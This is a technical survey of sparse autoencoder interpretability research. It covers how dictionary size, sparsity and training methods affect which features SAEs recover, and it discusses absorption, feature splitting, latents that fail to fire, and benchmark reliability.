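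The SAEs were trained on text very similar to Sonnet's own training data, so the researchers could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' data or in Sonnet's matters. If Sonnet represents rare concepts weakly because they seldom appeared in its training data, the small size of those representations could explain part of the curve. If only the SAEs' data matter, a researcher could lower the threshold by training the SAE on different text.

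### The recovery principle

The allocation model assumed that features are perpendicular. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved a weaker guarantee without that assumption. In their model, every activation vector is a sum of at most *k* of *M* feature directions, and no combination of up to 2*k* directions comes close to cancelling out.

They first asked whether a different dictionary could describe the same vectors equally well. If the inputs include every combination of *k* features at sufficiently varied strengths, any dictionary that rebuilds every vector exactly must use at least *k* active latents on some vectors. If that dictionary has fewer than *M* latents, it must use at least 2*k* on some vectors.

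In their illustration, someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk invents one word for the pair. The word shortens descriptions when the two appear together, but a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalk-tree" and "no sidewalk". A vocabulary with separate words for tree and sidewalk would also need two words to describe the pair.

Real dictionaries are smaller than *M* and only approximate. For these, Peng and colleagues proved what they call the recovery principle. Number the features from most to least common. A dictionary of *m* latents recovers feature *i* if

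$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

The sum is the total frequency of all features beyond the *m* most common, and *C* is a constant that does not depend on *m* or *M*. Recovery here means both direction recovery and activation recovery. The learned direction can be arbitrarily close to the true one, and the F1 of the latent's firing arbitrarily close to 1, but requiring a closer match makes *C* larger.

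The total frequency of the tail appears in the theorem because a dictionary of *m* latents could hold the *m* most common features. It would then make errors only on tokens that contain a feature from the tail, so the lowest achievable loss is at most proportional to the tail's total frequency. The theorem applies to any dictionary whose loss is within a constant factor of the lowest. Failing to recover feature *i* adds loss proportional to $p_i$, so such a dictionary must recover the feature if $p_i$ is large enough compared with the tail's total frequency.

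Peng and colleagues spend most of their proof showing that leaving a feature out of the dictionary must raise the loss. They show that the best set of latents changes little between nearby vectors, so one set has to serve a whole region. This prevents a dictionary from using a different mixture of latents for every slightly different vector, without any latent matching a feature. The set that serves a region must span nearly the same space as the features active there, and comparing regions that share only one feature isolates that feature. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of the theorems and published computer-checked proofs.

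The theorem requires that each feature sometimes occur without each of the others, because no method could separate two features that always occur together. It also assumes that all features vary over the same range of strengths, so it covers differences in how often features occur but not in how large they are. By the *ps*² argument, a smaller feature should need to occur more often to get a place in the dictionary, although the theorem does not prove this.

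The guarantee is weak when there are many features and their frequencies fall slowly. If the frequency of the *i*th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-a}$, with *a* above 1, the theorem covers a number of features proportional to $m^{1-1/a}$, which is a shrinking share of the dictionary as the dictionary grows. With a million latents, far more than a million features and *C* set to 1, it covers about 1,000 features if *a* is 2 and about 63 if *a* is 1.5. Under Zipf's law, where *a* is 1, and with ten times as many features as latents, even the most common feature does not meet the condition.

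Peng and colleagues say that the bound is not tight, and in their simulations SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features. One likely reason is that the theorem covers every dictionary with a low enough loss, including ones that training would never produce. The allocation model predicts a latent for each of the *m* most common features, which is far more than the bound guarantees. The measurements on Sonnet are closer to the allocation model, since the threshold fell in proportion to the number of alive latents.

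### Tests on two embedding models

If the recovery principle holds, SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different data, should share the latents that correspond to common features. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on the vectors of 90 million texts. Each SAE kept 32, 64 or 128 latents active per text, depending on its size.

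They matched latents one to one between dictionaries and counted a match if the cosine similarity of the decoder directions was at least 0.7. Of the 4,096 directions in a mid-sized dictionary, 72.6 percent for the Gemini model and 69.4 percent for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Matching latents by the correlation of their activations instead gave 59.7 and 66.4 percent. Latents that fire more often were more likely to persist, as the principle predicts.

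One experiment compared SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on the full collection of datasets and on four parts of it: the datasets built from Wikipedia, the remaining datasets, and two random groups of datasets. Depending on the pair of dictionaries, 26 to 59 percent of the directions matched. For principal components fitted to the same data, the highest share was 15 percent and the median was 1 percent. PCA is a weak baseline, because slight changes in the data can freely rotate components with similar variance among themselves.

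These results show that much of an SAE's dictionary is reproducible, but not that the reproducible directions are the network's features, because SAEs with the same design could make the same mistakes. Matching two dictionaries is also a much weaker test for rare features than for common ones. The Gemini dictionary has about 3,000 persistent directions, 2.3 percent of the largest dictionary, and the test did not check whether the other 128,000 latents would reappear in a still larger one. Embedding models may also differ from the layers of a language model, where each token has its own vector, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing those layers next.

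### Unstable and splitting latents

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same network and data with different random seeds learned different sets of latents. Two such dictionaries cannot both be complete lists of the network's features. Each might contain a different selection from a much longer list, or some latents might be mixtures of features that vary with the SAE's initialization.

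The recovery principle allows two runs to share some features and differ in others. Two runs of the same size are a special case of the theorem, so they should agree on the most common features if both reach a low enough loss. The theorem does not guarantee agreement on the other features, which may make up most of the dictionary. Peng and colleagues varied the size and the data in the tests described above, so the prediction for different seeds is an inference from the theorem.

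In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrower latents in place of one latent from a smaller dictionary. A latent for San Francisco in Sonnet's smallest dictionary corresponds to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also contain latents for concepts missing from the smallest, including a group about earthquakes, so splitting accounts for only some of the added latents.

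Peng and colleagues explain feature splitting using the example of a broad feature, "pet", and two narrower ones, "dog" and "cat", that never occur without it. With one latent available, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little of the other two, and the latent fires on every pet. With two latents, the best directions are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so neither latent fires on every pet. With three, each feature can have its own latent, and the "pet" latent again fires on every pet.

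This pattern appeared in the Gemini model for texts with words that begin with "a". The table shows the recall of the latent that best matched the broad feature, on texts with four two-letter beginnings.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

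In the 2,048-latent dictionary, separate latents fired on most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" texts. Each latent's direction combined the general direction for "a" with one for its specific beginning. The largest dictionary contained both the broad latent and the narrower ones.

The dip in the middle disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries keep as many latents active as the largest ones. This suggests that splitting comes largely from allowing too few active latents, since one latent for "pet plus dog" can replace two separate ones. Across three sets of nested categories (word beginnings, places and biological species), average F1 was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents for both broad and narrow categories.

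They suspect that the sparsity penalty on the Sonnet dictionaries was too strong. This would explain why latents for places around San Francisco have similar directions, since each might contain a shared component for the region. In the Gemini model, the median cosine similarity between the latents for different beginnings with "a" fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one of 131,072. Nobody has reported the corresponding test on Sonnet.

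Mixing also affects features that are only correlated. One latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary fired on texts about mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate latents for these. A dictionary much too small to give a feature its own latent can therefore still detect it, with low precision, through a shared one.

### Curved features that take many latents

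The allocation model gives each feature at most one latent because a second one would not reduce the loss further. A feature can get more than one if it is a curve or surface instead of a single direction, like the circle of weekdays. Michaud and colleagues call such a feature a manifold. When they trained SAEs on points from a circle, the latents spread out to cover it, each firing on a short arc. Adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly until the circle had dozens of them.

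If a curved feature is common, reconstructing it slightly better may reduce the loss more than adding a latent for a new feature. Suppose a curved feature is present on 1 token in 100, and its loss with *n* latents is $n^{-0.25}$. Adding a latent to the first thousand reduces the average loss by about 0.00000044. A latent for an ordinary feature of size 1 reduces it by less if the feature is rarer than about 1 in 2.2 million, even without a sparsity penalty, so the curve would get another latent before that feature got any.

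Michaud and colleagues assumed that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-a}$, and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents represent it. If β is larger than *a* − 1, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary size $m$. If β is smaller, it grows only as $m^{(1+\beta)/a}$. With *a* = 1.5 and β = 0.25, a dictionary ten times larger would find about seven times as many features.

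A single curved feature can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In a simulation with *a* = 1.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a curve and all the others ordinary. When the loss on the curve fell slowly enough with each added latent, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents went to the curve. Counting latents would overestimate the number of features found by a factor of more than 30.

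Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste many latents on a single curved feature, because nobody knows the true frequencies of features or the shapes of curved ones. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs did not cover the surface with many latents, and the loss soon stopped improving. Real features probably vary in strength too, which would make the problem less serious. A dictionary that wastes latents on a curve should contain many latents with nearly identical directions. Michaud and colleagues compared the closest pairs of directions in SAEs for language and image models and found some differences, but the comparison did not settle the question.

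Peng and colleagues think that curves can come from ordinary features whose activations are correlated. Small groups of latents in their dictionaries traced out curved arrangements of dates and colours. If curves generally arise this way, covering one with several latents may be correct, and it would not make the count of features found less accurate.

### Ways to find rarer features

The simplest way to capture rarer concepts is to widen the dictionary. On the Sonnet figures, a concept ten times rarer requires ten times as many alive latents. It also requires more data, ten times as many tokens if training has to see a concept some fixed number of times. Compute is proportional to latents times tokens, so reaching concepts ten times rarer would take about a hundred times as much.

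Choosing the dictionary size to minimise the loss does not ensure this balance. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps as the computing budget increased. Under this scaling, concepts at a dictionary's frequency threshold appear fewer times in training as the dictionary grows, which may be one reason so many latents in the largest dictionary were dead.

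Training on text from a narrow domain raises the frequency of that domain's features. Suppose a medical term occurs on 1 in 10 million tokens of general text, and only in medical articles, which make up a thousandth of that text. In a collection of medical articles, it would occur on 1 in 10,000 tokens. If the Sonnet relation holds there, the term would have an even chance of getting its own latent with about 10,000 alive latents, compared with 10 million for general text. Common features from other domains would also no longer take up latents.

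A feature present on every token of the narrow collection, such as "this text is medical", would no longer get its own latent, because the decoder's fixed offset can reproduce any constant part of the activation vector. The approach also requires the model to have stored the feature at a usable size, and the researcher has to choose the domain in advance. The gain from extra chat data in Smith and colleagues' harmful-intent study is indirect evidence that the approach helps, although harmful intent is not a particularly rare feature.

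Vafaii and colleagues developed BeFOND, which multiplies the update by the inverse of a matrix that records how often each latent, and each pair of latents, is expected to fire. For an isolated feature, this means dividing by *p*, which cancels the factor that slows learning. They prove that the error in every decoder direction then shrinks at the same rate, provided that the expected firing matches the firing in the batch and the activations stay fixed during the update.

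BeFOND also replaces the encoder. An ordinary encoder computes each latent from one weighted sum, and Vafaii and colleagues prove that no such sum can give the exact probability that a feature is present if its direction partly overlaps another's. BeFOND repeatedly adjusts all latents for each input, so a latent that accounts for part of the vector reduces the evidence for overlapping latents.

They tested the method on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of artificial activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Every dictionary had 16,384 latents, enough for one per feature. The table gives the average F1 on the rarest quarter of the features. The modified versions include changes such as reviving inactive latents and lowering the learning rate towards the end of training.

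| Method | F1, rarest quarter | F1, modified version |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU (a learned cut-off for each latent) | 0.187 | 0.729 |
| BatchTopK (a limit on active latents per batch) | 0.298 | 0.585 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | 0.405 | 0.846 |
| Matching pursuit (picks latents one at a time) | 0.824 | – |
| BeFOND | 0.952 | – |

The standard SAEs had as many latents as the benchmark has features, so a shortage of latents cannot explain their low scores. About half of the latents in the JumpReLU dictionaries were dead, which left thousands of features without a detector. The recovery principle does not predict these failures, because no features lie beyond the *m* most common when *m* equals *M*. But the principle applies only if training reaches a loss close to the best possible, and these SAEs probably did not. The simplest version of the theorem also excludes hierarchical features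 like the benchmark's.

The update rule probably accounts for only part of BeFOND's lead. Matching pursuit also chooses latents separately for each input, and it scored 0.824 without the new rule. In a comparison of variants, BeFOND's rare-feature F1 reached 0.280 after 1,000 updates, higher than versions with plain gradient learning reached after 100,000. But Vafaii and colleagues tuned each variant separately, and plain gradient learning is a weaker baseline than the Adam optimiser used in the other SAEs.

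The rarest feature in the benchmark is present on about 1 input in 2,000, so it appeared roughly 90,000 times in BeFOND's training. The target feature of the idealised layer is 50 times rarer. It would appear in only about 2 percent of the benchmark's batches of 2,048 inputs, and no rule for scaling updates can add examples to the other batches.

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Vafaii and colleagues could not check rare features directly on Gemma 2 2B. They instead measured how well a single latent could answer each of 113 yes-or-no questions collected by Kantamneni and colleagues. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND averaged 78.9 percent accuracy, compared with 77.4 percent for the Matryoshka SAE. After training on about 6 million tokens, it matched a published SAE trained on 8 billion. BeFOND's current implementation takes 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK on the same amount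 of training data, so the extra computation per token offsets much of the reduction in tokens.

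## Features that have a latent which fails to fire

An SAE can have a latent for a feature and still miss it on many of the tokens where the feature is present, because the decoder stores the feature's direction while the encoder separately determines when the latent fires.

### How the encoder decides

For each latent, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries and adds an offset, as a linear probe does. A negative offset stops interference from making the latent fire. The encoder then applies a cut-off, which differs between designs. A standard SAE sets negative totals to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets every total below a learned threshold to zero. A top-k SAE sets all but a fixed number of the highest totals to zero, along with any negative totals that remain.

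Suppose a latent in the idealised layer has encoder weights that point exactly along its feature's direction. Interference adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.156, so an offset of −0.67 allows false alarms on 1 token in 100,000.

| Strength of the feature | Typical total after the offset | Occurrences on which the latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 98% |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 58% |
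| 0.5 | −0.17 | 14% |
| 0.3 | −0.37 | 1% |

The direction is perfect in every row, so the latent would score perfectly on a test of direction recovery. When the feature's strength varies across tokens, the same latent detects the strong occurrences and misses most of the weak ones. Moving the offset to −0.39 would raise recall at strength 0.5 from 14 to 76 percent. But the latent would then fire on about 1 in 160 tokens without the feature, and for a feature present on 1 token in 100,000, nearly all of its firings would be false positives.

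The penalty on total activity makes weak occurrences harder to detect because it pushes every latent's value towards zero. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured this effect on a small artificial network. For each trained SAE, Bal kept the same latents active and refitted only their values to minimise the reconstruction error. In an SAE trained with the activity penalty, the values rose by 22.5 percent on average and the error fell by 91 percent. In a top-k SAE, which has no such penalty, the average value hardly changed.

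A top-k SAE keeps only the k latents with the highest totals, so a latent can fail to fire even when its total is well above zero. If k is 3 and the four highest totals on a token are 2.1, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.8, the latent with 0.8 doesn't fire. It would fire with the same total if the feature behind the 1.6 were absent. The limit also caps recall. If 100 features are active on each token and k is 32, a dictionary with one latent per feature misses at least 68 features on every token. A BatchTopK SAE sets the limit for a whole batch, so a token with many active features can use more latents than one with few.

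### Why training rewards absorption

Weak occurrences of a feature are the easiest to miss, but absorption can also keep a latent from firing on strong ones. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for "starts with S" that fires on 95 percent of the tokens beginning with S but fails on an arbitrary 5 percent, where a more specific latent, such as one for the word "short", fires instead.

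Suppose the token "short" contains two perpendicular features, "starts with S" and the word "short", each at strength 1. If each has its own latent, the two values add up to 2. If the word's latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reproduce the same vector with a value of 1.41 while the "starts with S" latent stays at zero, so the total activity is lower. In a top-k SAE, this merging also frees one of the k places for another latent. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that both kinds of sparsity constraint favour merging whenever the reconstruction is equally good.

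The S latent must also not fire on "short", or it would add the S direction a second time. Its encoder can prevent this by subtracting the "short" direction. For example, weights of 1 along the S direction and −1 along the "short" direction give a reading of 1 on "snake" and 0 on "short". Probes tilt in the same way to avoid interference from neighbouring features, but here the tilt makes the latent miss true occurrences of the S feature.

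A word can absorb the S feature only if it has its own latent. A wider dictionary gives latents to rarer words, so more latents can absorb the feature. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chanin and colleagues, who described absorption in 2024, found that absorption gets worse as the dictionary widens.

### Measuring absorption with first letters

Spelling is a convenient test because the correct answer is known for every token. Chanin and colleagues identified the main latents for each first letter, then looked for tokens where those latents failed to capture the letter and other latents captured it instead. Karvonen and colleagues found by inspection that this method missed some cases. Their version also counts partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature, and it works at every layer of a model.

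Jin and colleagues compared four SAE designs on the language model Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,536 latents, of which 100 are active on average. The table gives averages over five training runs. The second score measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, with 1 meaning no change.

| SAE design | Absorption rate | Predictions preserved |
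|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE (penalises similar decoder directions) | 0.082 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.960 |

C2R, Jin and colleagues' own method, adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of tokens instead of one token at a time. For each latent, the penalty takes the square root of the sum of its squared values across the batch. Suppose a batch has 100 tokens that start with S, one of which is "short". With separate latents, the S latent contributes 10 and the word's latent 1, totalling 11. With absorption, the S latent contributes 9.95 and the word's latent 1.41, totalling 11.36, so absorption now gets the larger penalty. The penalty applies to each latent and the latent closest to it in direction, and it falls to zero as the two directions approach a right angle.

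The proof that C2R discourages absorption depends on a condition that held for 88.1 percent of the 4,555 absorption pairs Jin and colleagues checked. C2R's advantage over OrtSAE is within the variation between training runs. They prefer C2R to the Matryoshka design because it preserves predictions better, but the difference in this comparison is only 0.003. For detecting general features, the Matryoshka SAE's lower absorption rate probably matters more. The rates in the table are for first-letter features, though, and may not carry over to other general features, such as "mammal" or "colour".

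### The threshold in HiPACE

Zhang and colleagues calculated when a single shared latent becomes cheaper than several specific ones. They considered a family with one parent and several children, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear. Each child's direction is the parent's direction, of length 1, plus a part of its own with length α. The children's own parts are perpendicular to each other and to the parent. When *c* children are active together, their vectors add up, and the SAE can represent the sum in two ways:

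- **One latent per child.** The reconstruction is exact and *c* latents are active.
- **One latent for the parent.** Only one latent is active, but the children's own parts are lost, which leaves a squared error of α²*c*.

The penalty λ in this calculation is a fixed charge for each active latent, whatever its value. The two options cost λ*c* and α²*c* + λ. The parent latent is therefore at least as cheap when

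$$\lambda \geq \alpha^2\,\frac{c}{c-1}$$

If α is 0.5 and three children are active, the threshold for λ is 0.375. At λ = 0.3, the loss is 0.9 with separate latents and 1.05 with the parent latent. At λ = 0.5, the losses are 1.5 and 1.25, so the parent latent gives the lower loss. The threshold falls towards α² as more children are active together. With only one child active, the parent latent always gives the higher loss, because it doesn't reduce the number of active latents and still leaves an error.

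Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption, but it is the reverse of the S example. Above the threshold, the general latent fires and the specific ones disappear, whereas in the S example the specific latent fires and the general one does not. They point out this difference and say that their theorem does not predict the kind of absorption in the S example. HiPACE explains how a dictionary can lose its latents for apples and pears while keeping one for fruit, but not why an S latent fails to fire on "short".

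The first test of the formula used simulated families covering 30 combinations of family size and α. In every combination, the parent latent began to have the lower loss on half of the samples at a penalty within 5.3 percent of the predicted one. This test calculated the loss of both options directly, without training an SAE, so it mainly checks the algebra. In a harder test, trained top-k SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 combinations. The four exceptions all had 16 children, and their dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for individual children.

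The evidence from a real model is mixed. Zhang and colleagues used published SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and families of nouns from the dictionary database WordNet. They preregistered a test of whether families with a lower predicted threshold show more merging, with a correlation of −0.6 or lower counting as success. The correlation was +0.41, which they traced to family size dominating their measure of merging.

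They then developed a different measure, which compares how well decoder directions match the parent with how well they match the children. They settled on this measure before applying it to new families. The correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, and randomly assembled families did not reproduce them. Testing on new families makes this result more credible than the usual second attempt. But the predictions used each family's size instead of the number of children active together, and the SAEs limited the number of active latents instead of using a penalty λ. The results therefore support a link between family structure and merging more than they support the exact formula.

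### Latents that fall silent when inputs are combined

A latent can also fail to fire on the feature it detects because an unrelated feature is present too. Suppose its encoder gives a total of 0.4 when only feature A is present, and feature B lowers the total by 0.5. The latent then fires on A alone but not when B is also present.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, used artificial activations to test how often a feature's latent fails to fire. They gave 10, 50 or 100 known features nearly perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and trained SAEs with between 8 and 100 latents. For each pair of features, they recorded which latents fired on each feature alone and which fired when both were present. If the features combine cleanly, the latents that fire on the pair should be exactly those that fire on either feature alone.

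Here recall is the share of the expected latents that still fire on the combined input, and precision is the share of the firing latents that were expected. In narrow SAEs trained on 10 features, precision stayed close to 1 while recall fell, so combining features stopped some expected latents from firing but seldom activated unexpected ones. Bolik and colleagues suggest that latents in a narrow dictionary mix parts of several features, so adding a second feature can push a latent's total below the cut-off.

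Losses in this test were moderate, with most scores between 0.8 and 1.0, and wider SAEs lost less. In 1,000 dimensions with up to 5,000 features, scores were poor when the SAE had far fewer latents than there were features, and rose sharply as the number of latents approached the number of features. Another version of the test used feature directions from the decoder of an SAE trained on a real language model. Its scores were lowest at about 200 latents, where combining inputs stopped expected latents from firing and made unexpected ones fire.

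Bolik and colleagues tested real language models on 200 sequences of phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel", with up to five adjectives before each noun. They compared the latents active on the noun with and without the adjectives. Typically, between 20 and 60 percent of the noun's latents stopped firing when adjectives were added, and more stopped with more adjectives. They had expected most of the latents to keep firing, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

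They also checked how far the silenced latents were from firing. In the middle layers, about 60 percent would have fired on the activations of an earlier layer. Of these, about 80 percent had a total close to zero on the noun at the layer where they went silent, and only a few had a strongly negative total. A cut-off that removes weak readings explains this better than a second feature that strongly opposes the first.

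Absorption could explain some of the losses, since a latent for yellow tools might replace one for tools. But Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, lost latents at broadly similar rates. For top-k SAEs, some loss is unavoidable, because the number of active latents is fixed and each new one displaces another.

Not all of these losses are missed activations. A language model processes the adjectives before the noun, so the noun's activation vector may contain different features in "yellow shovel" than in "shovel". Without knowing which features are present, nobody can tell how many of the silenced latents should have fired. The artificial test does not have this problem, but its losses were much smaller.

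### How reliably latents fire on similar texts

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for missed activations without first naming the feature. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages on which it fired, including the ten that activated it most strongly. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten new texts with the same properties. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

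They left out any description of what the latent detects. In early trials, adding automatically written descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were often too general. Leaving descriptions out also avoids counting a latent as failing when it doesn't match a bad description.

The method depends on the generated texts containing the feature. To check this, annotators who did not know where each text came from rated 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latent. They judged 79 percent of these indistinguishable from the passages on which the latent fired, compared with 83 percent of real passages that had activated the latent. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated.

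In a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million latents, Tian and colleagues found 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of how well a description predicts their firing. Most of these fired on more than half of the new texts that fit their descriptions, but 82 fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. A latent with a clear description may therefore still fail to fire when the description applies.

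Latents were less sensitive in wider dictionaries, with average sensitivity falling from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline persisted after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often latents fire, and it appeared in all seven SAE designs they tested on smaller dictionaries. It also appeared in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, so absorption may not be the only cause. At a given width, SAEs with more active latents per token had higher sensitivity, as one would expect if a tight limit on active latents stops some from firing.

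Widening a dictionary to reach rarer features therefore makes the average latent fire less reliably. The drop is small next to the gain in coverage, since 16 times as many latents lowered average sensitivity by about 0.07. But these averages cover only latents that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and fired again on at least 90 percent of their passages after the passages were cut to about 20 tokens. These two filters removed 51 percent of latents in the SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79 percent in those with a million.

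The frequency filter also excludes the latents that miss the most occurrences of their feature. The idealised layer's target feature, present on 1 token in 100,000, would occur about 20 times in 2 million tokens. A latent that detected fewer than three quarters of those occurrences would fire fewer than 15 times, so the study would exclude it. The method also provides little evidence about weak occurrences, which the cut-off is most likely to remove, because the examples are mostly the latent's strongest.

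### Latents that match a feature but never fire for it

In July 2026, Bal found latents that match a feature's direction almost perfectly but never fire for it, an extreme version of the problem. He trained a small network to compress 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. The network stored 22 features and dropped the 10 least important. He then trained two top-k SAEs with 128 latents each on the network's activations. The one that kept 4 latents per input recovered the feature directions well, and the one that kept 13 recovered them poorly.

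The audit matched each feature to the latent with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring the sign. A cosine similarity of at least 0.90 counted as recovery. Bal then ran three tests on each pair:

1. He presented 500 inputs containing only that feature and counted how often the latent fired.
2. He set the latent to zero on those inputs and measured how much the network's output for the feature fell.
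3. He presented inputs without the feature, forced the latent to a fixed value, and measured how much the output for the feature rose.

In the first run, the matched latent never fired for 17 of the 22 features in the poor SAE. The paper's abstract describes this as 77 percent of the features that pass the recovery bar, but the percentage is of all 22 matched pairs, and the text identifies only one of the 17 as above 0.90. A second run, with the sources of randomness removed, gives a better estimate. The good SAE recovered all 22 directions, and 2 of the matched latents never fired. The poor SAE recovered 18, and 3 of the matched latents never fired.

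The two silent matches in the good SAE had cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998. Both came from pairs of features that the network stored in opposite directions, as Elhage and colleagues' toy network also did. For example, features 1 and 8 had a cosine similarity of −0.9998 and shared the same closest latent. When feature 1 is present, the latent's total is positive and the latent fires, but when feature 8 is present, the total is negative and the encoder sets it to zero.

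Setting this latent to zero has no effect on feature 8 because the latent was already zero. Forcing it to a negative value raised the output for feature 8 by 310 times the average change in the other features. This ratio was between 143 and 310 in all five such pairs across the two SAEs. The latent therefore steers feature 8 very effectively, even though it can't be used to detect it. The encoder can never produce a negative value, so the steering result shows that the latent's direction is right but doesn't show when the latent fires.

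If the sign counts, the closest latent has a cosine similarity of about −1 with feature 8, so it would not count as a detector. Bal argues that better training cannot remove the problem, because a more accurate SAE learns the shared axis more precisely. But a second latent pointing the other way would detect feature 8, and a dictionary of 128 latents has room for one. The audit tested only the closest match for each feature, so it would have missed a second latent with a slightly lower absolute cosine similarity. The audit therefore shows that the matching rule can select the wrong latent, but not that the SAE failed to detect the feature.

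Latents silenced by competition with other latents gave less stable results. In the poor SAE, one latent with a cosine similarity of 0.924 was so close to the top-k cut-off that tiny rounding differences between computers changed its result. The audit counted 18 recovered features and 3 silent latents on Linux, but 19 and 4 on Windows.

Anyone claiming that an SAE has recovered a feature should therefore specify what was recovered. For monitoring, the latent has to fire when the feature is present, which can be checked by running the encoder once on suitable inputs. For steering, the latent needs the right direction and sign, and it can have both without ever firing. Among latents that fired, cosine similarity also correlated less with the effect of removing the latent in the poor SAE (0.47) than in the good one (0.86), though each figure comes from about 20 pairs in a single training run.

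Bal repeated the audit on a published SAE for the language model GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a lower bar of 0.5. Seven concepts passed, too few to estimate how often a matched latent fails to fire, and the matched latent never fired for one of them. He estimated each concept's direction from eight prompts with the concept and eight without it, far fewer than the difference of averages needs in the idealised layer. The same latent was the closest match for eight of the concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It may combine several features, or the estimated directions may share an error unrelated to the concepts.

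## Recovery of known features in artificial data

Bal had to estimate each concept's direction in GPT-2 from sixteen prompts, so a poor match could come from the SAE or from the estimate. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the activation vectors themselves. They choose a set of directions, decide at random which features are present in each example and how strongly, add up the scaled directions, and give the SAE only the sums. They then know every feature and which examples contain it, so they can count the SAE's misses exactly. In a real network, they can check only the concepts that somebody thought to label.

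### Scoring a dictionary against the true features

The simplest score matches each true feature to the latent whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with it. Researchers report the average of these similarities, or the share of features above a threshold such as 0.8. Even a random dictionary has an average well above zero, because in 100 dimensions the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with any given feature. One latent can also count for several features. In the two-dimensional example, a latent midway between "cat" and "happy" has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each, so both would count as recovered at the 0.8 threshold.

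One-to-one matching prevents this double counting. It pairs each latent with at most one feature, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity. The average similarity of the pairs is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). If the dictionary has fewer latents than features, the unmatched features do not affect the average.

Both of these scores measure direction recovery. To measure activation recovery, researchers treat each latent as a detector for the feature that best matches its decoder direction, compute the latent's F1 score, and average over the latents. This average again omits features that have no matching latent.

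*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) shows the limits of MCC and F1 with two controls on SynthSAEBench, the benchmark of 16,384 known features on which Vafaii and colleagues tested their rare-feature update rule. One is an artificial "perfect oracle" with 4,096 latents, which has the exact directions of the 4,096 most common features and returns their exact strengths. Its MCC and F1 are both 1, although it has no latent for the other 12,288 features. The other control is a trained SAE with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. The MCC cannot change, because the dictionary still contains the same directions. F1 should fall sharply, because each latent is now scored as a detector for a feature that its encoder does not detect.

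### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features. Each feature appeared in 1 example in 160 on average, with a strength near 1, so an average of 20 were active per example. They trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents and an average of 20 active per example, matching the true numbers. In a second test, they varied the feature frequencies from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, keeping the average at about 20 active features.

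| SAE design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The three designs that failed when features were equally frequent still explained about 67 percent of the variance. An SAE can combine any 20 of its 3,200 directions, with any positive value for each, so it can approximate most of a vector of 100 numbers without using the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it strictly limits the number of active directions for each input, which leaves less room for such alternatives than a limit across a whole batch.

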